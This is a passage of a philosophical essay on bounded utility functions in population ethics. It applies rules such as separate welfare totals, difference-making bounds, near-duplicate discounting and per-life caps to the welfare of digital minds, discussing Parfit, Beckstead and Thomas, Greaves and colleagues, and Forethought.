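One could bound good and bad welfare separately, so that happy strangers don't affect the value of relieving pain. If G is the total welfare of all good lives and B is the total amount by which bad lives fall below zero, utility could be G/(K + G) − B/(K + B), which stays between −1 and 1. One could also bound only good welfare, either with separate totals, as in G/(K + G) − B/K, or with a function of total welfare W that equals W/K when W is negative.

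The table shows how much relieving one sufferer adds to utility under each rule. Every world also contains the 10^11 other good lives.

| Rule | 10^15 sufferers | 10^15 sufferers and 10^15 happy minds | 100,000 sufferers and 10^15 happy minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total, bounded both ways | 10^-18 | 8.3 × 10^-13 | 10^-18 |
| One total, bounded above only | 10^-12 | 8.3 × 10^-13 | 10^-18 |
| Separate totals, both bounded | 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 10^-12 |
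| Separate totals, only goodness bounded | 10^-12 | 10^-12 | 10^-12 |

If happiness and suffering are totalled separately, the number of happy minds doesn't affect the value of relieving suffering. But if both totals are bounded, other sufferers still reduce that value, and relief counts for far too little compared with creating good lives. In the world with 10^15 sufferers and no happy digital minds, creating one more good life adds as much utility as relieving about 830,000 sufferers. This is because good lives are still scarce there and count almost fully, while suffering is so common that each case counts for very little.

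Using separate totals also loses an advantage of the original function, which always ranks guaranteed outcomes by their total welfare. With two separate curves, the presence of unaffected beings can reverse a choice between guaranteed benefits. If there were 10^15 happy minds and one sufferer, relieving that sufferer would be worth about a million extra good lives.

Parfit thinks we should give every sufferer the same weight in all three worlds, and only the rule in the last row does so. He still rejects that rule, which limits goodness but not badness, because of what it implies about large populations.

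### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit considers a limit on goodness as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the value of happiness in any period has an upper limit, extra lives that are barely worth living cannot always make up for worse lives. He combines this limit with the view that the badness of suffering has no limit.

The combination first leads to what he calls the Ridiculous Conclusion. Even a very good life usually contains some intense suffering. If goodness levels off and all suffering counts without limit, a large enough population of people with much better lives than ours would be worse than ten billion people living as we do. Suppose 10^15 digital minds each have two units of happiness and one of suffering. If the rule adds up happiness and suffering separately within each life, their combined value is 0.9995 − 1,000, or about −999, although every mind has a good life overall.

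To avoid this, Parfit distinguishes compensated suffering, which occurs in a life worth living, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in a life that is not. Adding people with good lives then makes nothing worse, even if they suffer at times. G and B are defined by counting whole lives, so they already include this distinction.

The Absurd Conclusion remains. Parfit imagines an enormous population in which nearly everyone lives far better than most people do today, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the badness of the diseased lives keeps growing, so with enough people the century is very bad. If the same lives are instead spread over many centuries, with ten billion people in each, every century is very good.

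The dependence on dates is even stranger for digital minds. Suppose there are 10^16 of them, one in a thousand suffers, and the rule with unlimited badness applies to each century separately. If they live in a thousand successive centuries, with 10^13 in each, every century has a value of about 0.9 and the total is about 899. If engineers run the computers a thousand times faster, the same lives fit into one century and the value falls to about −9, even though the minds would notice no difference.

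Applying one limit to the whole of history removes this dependence. But Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, point out that it leaves a similar problem, which they call "Another Absurd Conclusion". A very good population can become very bad as a whole if enough groups with the same mix of good and bad lives are added to it. For example, it might be good that life exists on Earth despite some suffering, but bad if many other planets had populations no worse off.

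The table counts only digital minds and applies a single limit to all of history. Each suffering mind has a welfare of −1, and each of the others has a welfare of 1.

| Share of minds that suffer | Population beyond which growth makes things worse | Population beyond which the whole is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 × 10^12 | 10^14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 1 in a million | 10^15 | 10^18 |
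| 1 in 10 billion | 10^17 | 10^22 |

If digital minds suffered at Parfit's rate of one in ten billion, a population of 10^15 would include only 100,000 who suffered, too few to matter much. If one in a thousand suffered, the same population would be slightly worse than no digital minds at all, even though the rest lived well.

Whether a digital mind's suffering is compensated can depend on how one counts digital minds. Suppose a system holds a thousand conversations at once and suffers in one of them. If a single subject has all thousand experiences, its life may be good overall, in which case the suffering is compensated. If each conversation has its own subject, one of the thousand subjects has a bad life, and nothing compensates for its suffering.

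A function of total welfare avoids the Absurd Conclusion because adding more of the same mixture of lives always raises the total, as long as the good lives outweigh the bad ones on average. But it does this by letting the happiness of strangers outweigh someone's suffering, which the separate totals were meant to prevent.

Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit himself later removed the limit on goodness. On what he called the Simple View, each life worth living is good in itself, and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. Each additional sufferer can then count fully without making a mostly happy population bad merely because it is large. But the Repugnant Conclusion becomes harder to avoid, and an agent who maximises expected value on this view is fanatical about good outcomes.

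In 1984, Parfit considered two ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without the limit. One is to hold that lives below a certain quality add no value, even if they are worth living. The other is to hold that no number of mediocre lives could be as good as one blissful life. He found that each implies a milder version of both problems. On either view, a future in which ten billion people have mediocre but worthwhile lives for every person who suffers could be worse than a future with no people.

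### Views that give priority to suffering

Under the rule with unlimited badness, all possible good lives together add less than 1 to utility, while a trillion suffering lives subtract 1, so no number of good lives could make up for them. Parfit finds this conclusion absurd, but someone who gives priority to preventing suffering may welcome it.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) examines an argument for the stronger claim that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. One premise is that adding good lives, however many, makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living are added too, even if those lives are only slightly bad. Another is that some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Replacing the slightly bad lives with that many terrible ones therefore makes the world even worse, so the terrible lives outweigh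 any population of good lives. The argument also relies on some further structural principles to reach its conclusion.

Francis calls the resulting view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, if we create someone who suffers enough, no number of happy lives created alongside can make up for it. Mogensen explores the view's disturbing implications and ways to reject the premises behind it. The view doesn't follow under the illustrative function, where the premise about terrible lives is false because enough slightly bad lives can always lower total welfare further.

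The view that ethics is only about solving problems avoids the dependence on dates that Parfit found strange. If happy lives never add positive value, his enormous population is equally bad whether its members live in one century or many. But this means that a single sufferer makes a world of any number of happy people worse than an empty one. Supporters can reply that the sufferer is a real victim, while an empty world has nobody in it to miss the happiness.

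### Fanaticism about suffering

Independent backgrounds don't affect choices made with the exponential function, but its lack of a lower bound makes an agent fanatical about avoiding suffering. Suppose the agent must choose between 10^14 suffering minds for certain and a gamble with probability p of 10^15 suffering minds and otherwise none. An agent who maximises expected total welfare accepts the gamble if p is below 10%. An agent with the illustrative function accepts it even when p is 99%. An agent with the exponential function accepts it only if p is below about 10^-391, and otherwise chooses certain suffering for 10^14 minds.

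Replacing the exponential fall with a straight line below zero makes the agent much less extreme. A chance of 10^-391 would no longer matter for 10^15 minds. But the agent is still negatively fanatical, because the same chance would matter if there were enough sufferers.

The possibility of infinite suffering makes this worse. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and searching for a way to achieve an infinite payoff that they are almost certain is impossible. Fanatics would probably keep searching and never build much of the utopia. Fanatics about suffering would face the same problem if they could spend everything on preventing an infinite hell that is almost certainly impossible.

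Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the practical effect might be limited for good outcomes, because a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to achieve both finite and infinite goods. This is less reassuring for suffering, because a more capable civilisation might be better at preventing it but might also be able to create far more of it.

These differences affect whether anyone should create digital minds at all. Suppose 10^11 good lives will exist regardless, and someone can create 10^15 digital minds that will either all have good lives or all suffer.

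| Rule | Highest chance of suffering at which the agent would create them |
|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 50% |
| Illustrative function | 45% |
| Bounded above, with a straight line below zero | 0.09% |
| Exponential function | 5 × 10^-435 |

If the chance of suffering is 20%, an agent with the illustrative function would create the minds, because the function's lower bound limits how much the bad outcome can count. If the function is instead a straight line below zero, the agent refuses even at a chance of one in a thousand. Suffering-focused critics would consider that refusal sensible, since nobody is harmed if the happy minds never exist. With the exponential function, the agent would require a chance of suffering lower than any realistic amount of safety testing could establish.

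## Placing the bound on something other than the total

In the cases so far, the value of helping one being depends on everyone else because the bounded function applies to total welfare. One could instead apply the same function to something narrower. The table compares the original rule with five ways of doing this, assuming the large world of 10^11 good lives and 10^15 good digital ones, all of them still to come.

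| What the bound applies to | Fall in the value of helping a human when the digital minds are added | Digital minds that match one human, at a 10% chance of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 830,000-fold | 7.5 million |
| The difference one act makes | none | 10 |
| Welfare in the agent's causal future | 830,000-fold | 7.5 million |
| Human and digital welfare separately | none | 8.3 million |
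| Total welfare, with near-duplicates discounted | almost none | 100 billion |
| Welfare within each life | none | 10 |

The near-duplicates row assumes that the digital minds are copies of 1,000 models and that copies of the same model overlap by 1%, in a sense explained below. Only the bound on the difference one act makes and the bound within each life give the same answers as an unbounded theory in both columns, and both have serious problems elsewhere.

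### The difference one act makes

An agent could work out how much welfare there would be if it did nothing, subtract this from the total under each option, and apply the bounded function to the difference. Welfare that the agent's choice doesn't affect then cancels out before the function is applied. In the earlier choice between a million good lives for certain and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of 10^20, the agent values the certain lives about 100 times as much as the gamble, whether or not 10^15 digital minds exist elsewhere.

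This rule also fits how many donors think. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to give. Giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction has higher expected value than giving it to a global health charity, but the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion. Many people in her position prefer the global health charity and say they dislike the risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if the risk they dislike is that their own gift will achieve nothing. Someone who was cautious about how well the world goes might have more reason to guard against extinction.

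Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences cannot come purely from benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They leave open whether something else might justify the preferences. They are arguing against aversion to risk in the difference one makes, but MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that their main counterexample works just as well against an upper bound on that difference. The version here uses numbers large enough to show the effect of the illustrative function. In this version, a coin toss determines the total number of good lives.

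| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10^12 | 0 |
| A | 2 × 10^12 | 10^12 |
| B | 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 + x |

Both A and B give a 1/2 chance of 10^12 lives. A's other possible result is 2 × 10^12 lives, and B's is x more, so B is better by stochastic dominance. But A makes a difference of 10^12 lives however the coin lands, and that difference is worth 0.5. B makes no difference on heads, and the difference it makes on tails is worth less than 1, so B's expected value is below 0.5. The agent therefore chooses A, however large x is.

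Agents who each follow the rule can also do badly as a group. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each save two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both are cautious about the difference they each make, they both choose the certain option, and together they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both had gambled, they would also have saved four lives, without any harm.

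A bound can make the loss much larger. Suppose 10^12 digital minds have neutral lives, and two developers can each give every mind one unit of welfare for certain or take a 50% chance of giving every mind 1,000 units. Again, exactly one gamble will succeed. Each developer values the safe option at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.4995, so both choose the safe option and every mind gets two units. If both had gambled, every mind would certainly have got 1,000. If no other welfare exists, developers who applied the same function to total welfare would avoid this result, because each would prefer to gamble whatever the other did.

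The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing. Suppose an agent must choose between 10^12 good lives for certain and a 50% chance of 10^15. If doing nothing would produce no lives, the agent narrowly prefers the sure lives. But suppose a programme that will create the 10^12 lives is already running, and doing nothing means letting it continue. The sure option then makes no difference, so it counts as 0. The gamble has an even chance of losing 10^12 lives, which counts as −0.5, or gaining almost 10^15, which counts as 0.999. Its expected value is about 0.25, so the agent now gambles, although the possible outcomes are the same as before.

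Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, but say that if no coherent baseline exists, this counts against all preferences that need one. Comparing each pair of options directly would avoid the baseline, but they warn that combining this method with risk aversion leads to cyclic preferences. The illustrative function produces a cycle with three projects and three equally likely situations. The table shows the number of good lives in trillions.

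| Project | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Q does better than P by a trillion lives in two situations and worse by two trillion in the third. The two gains count for 0.5 each and the loss for only 0.67, so the agent prefers Q to P. By the same reasoning, it prefers R to Q and P to R, although all three projects offer the same chances of the same results.

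The essay *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to treat every option as a possible default instead of giving inaction a special role. According to the essay, most versions of this repair let a third option change how two others compare, and they could support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does. Another repair is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them with the default's. In the coin example, sorting matches A's and B's worse results with the worse result of doing nothing, so B comes out ahead.

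But sorting results makes the background matter again. A rule that sorts them obeys stochastic dominance, and it still refuses long shots when the background is known. However, Wilkinson showed that when an independent background is uncertain enough, the long shot is better by stochastic dominance. The agent must then accept a gamble that it would refuse if it knew the background, whatever that background turned out to be.

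Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one act. If a single decision makes 10^15 neutral digital lives good, the difference is worth 0.999. If the agent instead helps the same minds in 1,000 separate decisions, each covering 10^12 of them, each decision is worth 0.5, and the values add up to 500. The agent would therefore weigh the same improvement much more heavily against a promise or a right if it were split across many decisions.

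### The difference humanity makes

Applying the bound to a whole civilisation avoids the problem of separate acts. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers a bound of this kind when asking how hard it would be for humanity to achieve most of the value it could. It calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "fussy" if few would. A view on which value is proportional to resources is fussy, because we could in principle reach 20 billion galaxies, and an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

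A bound can make a view easygoing if a modest civilisation could come close to it. A bound on the value of the whole universe would not have this effect if, as Forethought argues, alien civilisations leave humanity little room to change the total. The bound would have to apply to the difference humanity makes to the universe, which would leave alien civilisations out of the calculation, and be low enough for humanity to get fairly close to it.

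This version offers little help with the Egyptology objection. The Egyptians are part of humanity, so their welfare counts toward the difference humanity makes, as does the welfare of digital minds that humans build. The welfare of animals that lived before humans doesn't count, but excluding it makes digital minds have a larger effect on the value of helping a human. If prehistoric mammals had contributed 6.6 × 10^15 good lives' worth of welfare, then under a bound on the universe's total, the arrival of 10^15 digital minds would barely change that value. Under a bound on humanity's difference, their arrival would reduce it by the full factor of 830,000.

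Forethought also finds that a low bound on the difference humanity makes is easygoing only if good and bad things are added into one total before the bound applies. With separate totals, one bad star system among the 10^22 that humanity could settle might lose more than half the achievable value. But a single total leads to what Forethought calls "scale tipping". With the illustrative function, a world of 10^15 good lives and 10^15 equally bad ones has a utility of zero. Adding 1% more good lives raises this to 0.91, most of the way to the best possible world, even though nearly half the population is still suffering. Forethought thinks that views of this kind are not very plausible, partly because of scale tipping and partly because they violate stochastic dominance.

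### Welfare in the causal future

One could instead apply the bounded function only to welfare in a person's causal future, which contains all the events that their actions could still affect, given that no influence travels faster than light. This would leave out the ancient Egyptians, the prehistoric mammals and the inhabitants of unreachable galaxies.

A bound that leaves out remote lives still includes future digital minds, even if the agent's choice makes no difference to them. If 10^15 good digital lives will exist, helping a person today still adds only about 1/830,000 as much utility as it would without them. Beckstead and Thomas think that leaving out remote lives would not necessarily weaken their objection to timidity. They chose distant galaxies to make the argument vivid, but it can seem just as strange for a decision to depend so heavily on nearby lives that it does not affect.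 They also doubt that the best kinds of lives should count for less merely because they are far away.

Beckstead and Thomas cite C. D. Broad (1914), Thomas Hurka (1982), Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Act-utilitarian prisoner's dilemmas* (1989) and Erik Carlson (1995) on the problems with the restriction itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does what is best by its own standard, and the result is worse by everyone's standard than another they could have reached. Tarsney and Thomas found this pattern between people who live at different times and therefore count different sets of lives.

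Even a single agent can conflict with its later self, because lives leave the causal future as time passes. Suppose 10^15 good digital lives will take place over the next century, and 10^11 other good lives will come later. After the century ends, the agent will have to choose between a million extra good lives for certain and a 10^-8 chance of 10^20. While the digital lives are still ahead, the agent wants its later self to take the gamble. Once they are over, it will prefer the sure million, even though the options haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. It can foresee this, and would give up about nine million good lives now to commit itself to the gamble.

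The value of helping someone also rises as the digital minds die. If 10^15 digital lives are still to come, then once nine-tenths of them have ended, relieving the same pain adds about 98 times as much utility as before. Someone choosing between relieving one pain today and one a century from now would have to decide which moment's standard to use.

The restriction also violates stochastic dominance. In the coin example, suppose the 10^12 lives that exist on heads if the agent does nothing are in an unreachable galaxy. They don't count, so the agent compares 10^12 reachable lives for certain with an even chance of 2 × 10^12 + x. It chooses A over B however large x is, just as it would with a bound on the difference it makes.

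### Separate bounds for humans and digital minds

Someone mainly worried that digital minds will make human welfare nearly worthless could give each group its own bound. If humans have total welfare H and digital minds have total welfare D, utility could be H/(K + |H|) + D/(K + |D|). Digital minds then have no effect on the value of helping a human. In the large world, one more unit of welfare adds 8.3 × 10^-13 to utility if it goes to a human and about 10^-18 if it goes to a digital mind.

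The drawback of separate bounds is that equal benefits count very unequally. One unit for a human is worth as much as one unit for each of about 830,000 digital minds, even if everyone is certain that the digital minds are conscious. With a single bound, a large digital population makes the agent favour humans only if there is some doubt about whether digital minds have welfare. Separate bounds also have the same structure as Russell's model with nearby and distant lives, so no number of extra good digital lives could make up for losing about 1.2 billion good human ones.

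The rule gives more weight to whichever group has less welfare, and this need not be humans. If there are 10^11 good human lives and only a thousand digital minds, a unit of welfare for a digital mind counts 1.2 times as much as a unit for a human. If there were 10^15 good human lives instead, it would count about a million times as much.

Separate bounds also make the background matter when outcomes are certain, a problem that a single bound on the total has only with risky options. Suppose an agent can give either two units of welfare to a digital mind or one to a human, with certainty. With a single bound, it always chooses the two units. With separate bounds and 10^11 good human lives, it chooses them only until the welfare of other digital minds passes about 5.6 × 10^11, and then switches to helping the human.

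It is also unclear where to draw the line between groups. A digital mind could be a detailed simulation of a human brain. If a woman in the large world moved her mind to a computer, her claims would shrink 830,000-fold, even if her life felt the same afterwards. Dividing digital minds into more groups would also raise their combined value. 10^15 good digital lives are worth 0.999 as one group, but 500 as 1,000 groups of 10^12, each with its own bound.

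People might defend separate bounds by saying that humanity is distinctive. Forethought describes moral views on which human values are especially important, so that a future run by a digital majority could lose almost everything worthwhile. But this seems a better reason to preserve human culture or political influence than to treat a human's pain as worse than a digital being's equally intense pain. Forethought also warns that people may persuade themselves of convenient views about digital beings, and a rule that makes human claims hundreds of thousands of times stronger would be very convenient for humans.

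### Discounting near-duplicates

Another approach takes up David Manheim's question about variety and gives less weight to lives that closely resemble one another. If the range of possible lives is limited, a large enough population will cover most of it. A series of forum essays that includes *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends the view that value grows less than proportionally with population.

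Exact copies provide the strongest argument for the approach. Suppose a computer is simulating a person who is enjoying life, and someone offers to run the same calculation on a second computer. One might see no reason to pay for this, since everything that would happen on the second computer is already happening on the first. Doubling every transistor in one computer would also duplicate each step of the calculation, and it seems odd that this could double the simulated person's moral importance.

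Counting near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Suppose that n copies of a model count as n/(1 + (n − 1)s) separate lives, where s is the overlap between any two of them. Every copy counts in full if s is 0, and all n count as one life if s is 1. For values in between, the count approaches 1/s as n grows. Statisticians use the same formula to calculate how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is equivalent to. The table applies the formula to 1,000 models with 10^12 good copies each, and then applies the illustrative function to the adjusted total.

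| Overlap between copies of one model | Adjusted number of digital lives | Weight of a unit of welfare for one copy, compared with a unique being | Fall in the value of helping a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 1 | 830,000-fold |
| One in a billion | 10^12 | 0.001 | 3.6-fold |
| One in a million | 10^9 | 0.000001 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10^-10 | almost none |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10^-12 | almost none |

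Because there are so many copies, even a small overlap protects the value of helping humans, but it also makes each copy count for very little. At an overlap of 1%, giving one unit to a unique human is worth as much as giving one unit to each of ten billion copies, even if we are certain that the copies are conscious.

Nobody knows how much overlap copies of a real model would have. They start with the same learned parameters, so two of them given the same input could carry out the same calculation. But one might spend years as a companion to a lonely person while another checks tax returns, and overlap presumably depends on how similar their experiences are. If so, copies of one model could overlap less than two different models that do the same job.

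Humans also resemble one another, since they share most of their biology and many have had similar childhoods, jobs and illnesses. If each pair of humans overlaps by one part in a million, 10^11 humans count as about a million under the formula, and each person's welfare gets a hundred-thousandth of its full weight. To avoid this, one would have to show that digital copies are far more alike than humans are, or exempt humans from the rule.

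The discount is hardest to accept for pain. Suppose a digital mind is in agony and an engineer offers to end the pain. The value of ending it doesn't seem to depend on whether another copy is in similar agony elsewhere. Someone told that another person had already had exactly the same pleasant experience would hardly conclude that their own was less good, and a bad experience likewise seems no less bad because someone else has had it.

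Supporters can reply that the rule concerns how much value a world contains, not how good or bad an experience is for whoever has it. If two machines carry out exactly the same calculation, perhaps there is only one experience, in two places. Stopping one machine would then leave that experience unchanged. This reply is much weaker for near-duplicates. If two copies suffer in slightly different ways, there are two experiences, and stopping one copy reduces the suffering in the world.

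The rule also has strange implications for mistreatment. If the copies are identical, making a trillion of them suffer is no worse than making one suffer. Changing a detail in each copy's experience, such as the colour of a wall, could make the same amount of agony count for more. Applying the discount only to good lives would avoid this, but a large, mostly happy population of copies could then be bad overall because of the few that suffer, as with the separate totals for good and bad lives.

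If the value of helping a digital mind depends on what copies of it exist, that is also a form of background dependence. Before deciding how much a digital mind's pain matters, the agent would have to find out whether similar minds have lived before or exist in other galaxies. The same could be true for people, since an Egyptologist might discover that someone in ancient Thebes had lived a life much like one's own.

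A less troubling alternative is to count every being's welfare in full and treat variety as a separate good. Forethought mentions the risk that future people will fill the universe with identical, highly optimised lives even though diversity is morally important. It also suggests that value may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal. One can accept that such a world lacks something without thinking any clone's pain matters less. But counting welfare in full removes the limit that the discount was meant to provide.

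Even with the discount, value has no upper limit unless there is also a limit to how good a single life can be. A commenter on an earlier essay in the forum series made this point, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes and accepts. Someone who ignores an offer to create an enormous number of happy copies of Alice could still make sacrifices for a tiny chance of one copy with an enormous amount of utility. The essay therefore supports a bound on utility as a whole. Its author reports that when he imagines a utopia, further improvements seem to approach an optimum, whether they involve more happy people or one extremely happy person.

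### A bound within each life

The last proposal limits the value of each life and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a life with welfare w counts as 100w/(100 + |w|), so that no life is worth more than about 100 ordinary good ones. A good human life has a welfare of 1 and counts as about 0.99, however many other beings exist. So the agent doesn't need to know anything about Egyptians or distant digital minds, and it ranks the sure million lives and the long shot the same way in the small and large worlds.

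Digital minds with ordinary levels of welfare get the same weight as humans. If there is a 10% chance that they are conscious, one human counts as much as ten of them, as under an unbounded sum. The rule can also satisfy ex ante Pareto, provided we evaluate each being's own prospects with the same bounded function, because the overall value is then a sum of individual utilities.

The rule does limit the claims of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. A being with 1,000 units of welfare counts as about 91 good lives, and giving it one more unit adds about 1/119 as much value as giving one to a person with an ordinary good life. A trillion such beings have 10^15 units of welfare in total, but a world with that population is worth about a tenth as much as a world where 10^15 beings have one unit each. A bound on total welfare treats these two worlds as equally good.

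Such a limit is most plausible for extra years of life. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that additional happy years have bounded value, though they are sceptical of that view. It is less clear that the limit should apply to a digital mind whose designers have removed boredom, or to one that has more intense experiences instead of a longer life.

When the bound applies to each life, the population's value depends heavily on where one life ends and another begins. Suppose 1,000 models have 10^12 instances each, and every instance has one unit of welfare. If each instance is a separate being, the digital population is worth 9.9 × 10^14. If each model is a single being that has all its instances' experiences, no model can be worth more than 100, and the whole population is worth about 100,000.

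The rule also favours replacing long lives with many short ones. A digital mind that lives for a million years, with one unit of welfare each century, has 10,000 units and counts as 99. If its operator instead deletes the mind every century and starts a new one with the same level of welfare, the 10,000 minds count as about 9,900 in total. The rule therefore ranks the repeated deletions as a hundredfold improvement, though many people would consider them a serious loss. Forethought makes the general point that if each extra year adds less to lifetime well-being, a total utilitarian will think that a small population of very long-lived beings wastes most of the available value.

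The greatest problem is that the rule is fanatical about numbers, because it caps the value of each life but not the number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas observe that total utilitarianism and its variants put unbounded value on creating good lives, and that giving priority to the badly off or adding a concern for equality does not automatically change this. With a ceiling on each life, the agent still prefers a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people to saving one for certain. The rule also doesn't protect the agent against St Petersburg gambles in which the prizes are numbers of good lives.

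Software makes this a more practical problem, since an enormous prize could consist of many copies of an ordinary mind instead of one being with superhuman welfare. Adding a ceiling on the combined value of all lives would make the agent refuse such offers when the odds were low enough, but the value of helping one being would again depend on how many others there are.
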